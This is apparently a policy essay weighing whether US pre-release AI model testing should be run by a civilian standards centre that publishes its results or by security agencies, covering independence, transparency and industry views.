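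Being close to the White House may also help the testers by giving the center more prominence and perhaps more money, according to a view reported by the Associated Press. A small office inside a standards agency can easily lose an argument with a cabinet department, especially without a permanent director. Its findings are also of little use if they reach decision makers after a model is released.

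Nguyen argues that the government depends on models it didn't build and can't reproduce, so it has to influence companies through contracts, partnerships and the threat of taking its business elsewhere. An agency that buys a model can make testing a condition of the sale. He also values making commanders and agency heads clearly responsible for the systems they use. His argument is persuasive for AI the government uses but less so for public releases, because a company may not want a government contract, and the version it sells to the military may differ from the one it offers everyone else.

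Nguyen accepts that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it, and he wants Congress to fund independent evaluation. Horowitz thinks the memorandum's language on accountability is good, but he raises a more basic question about whether people will trust this White House to carry it out. If the White House's critics are right that it doesn't respect limits on its power, a chain of command that ends with the President offers little protection against misuse of the tests.

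### The argument for a civilian tester that publishes

A civilian tester can share its findings outside the government. Hospitals and banks can use the results to decide how quickly to repair their systems, and researchers can check the methods. The *Journal* reported that analysts thought this sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. The two joint reports of 2024 show how valuable sharing can be, since readers could see that o1 had trouble with its tools and give its low scores less weight.

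Critics quoted by the Associated Press also fear that the White House could politicise decisions about serious risks such as biological weapons, or soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argues for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The AP compares AI testing with government crash tests, in which officials run cars into walls, publish the data and set safety standards. The center, however, has no power to set compulsory standards. The comparison makes a good case for publishing results, but unlike crash-test data, a detailed account of a successful cyberattack could help somebody repeat it. A sensible rule would therefore let the center release scores and general conclusions but withhold working attacks.

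Companies have their own reasons to prefer the center. OpenAI discussed with administration officials the importance of preserving the center's power, and Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, praised its ability to run sophisticated tests. Analysts thought developers might change their release plans if they feared that security officials would judge a model risky and delay it. Some delay would be good if the model were dangerous, but a company that distrusts a voluntary tester may also share less with it.

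Both sides wanted testing, but David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation no matter who ran it. To fully answer this objection, a civilian or security tester would have to show that its tests find problems worth the delay, which is easier when some of the results are public.

The weakest part of the case for a civilian agency is the assumption that it would be independent. The center was in the Commerce Department both when the White House forced out Burns and when officials told it to stop publishing. The Commerce Secretary answers to the President just as the Defense Secretary does. Independence would require legal protection for the director and a duty to publish at least a summary of each test, and the center had neither.

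The 2024 memorandum's division of work still seems the better starting point. Security agencies would run the tests that require secret information, and the center would run the others and publish what it safely could. The reported halt is especially hard to defend for American models already on sale, because outside researchers and hostile governments can test them too. The GLM-5.2 report showed that the center could publish a general judgment of a model's hacking ability without giving instructions for an attack.
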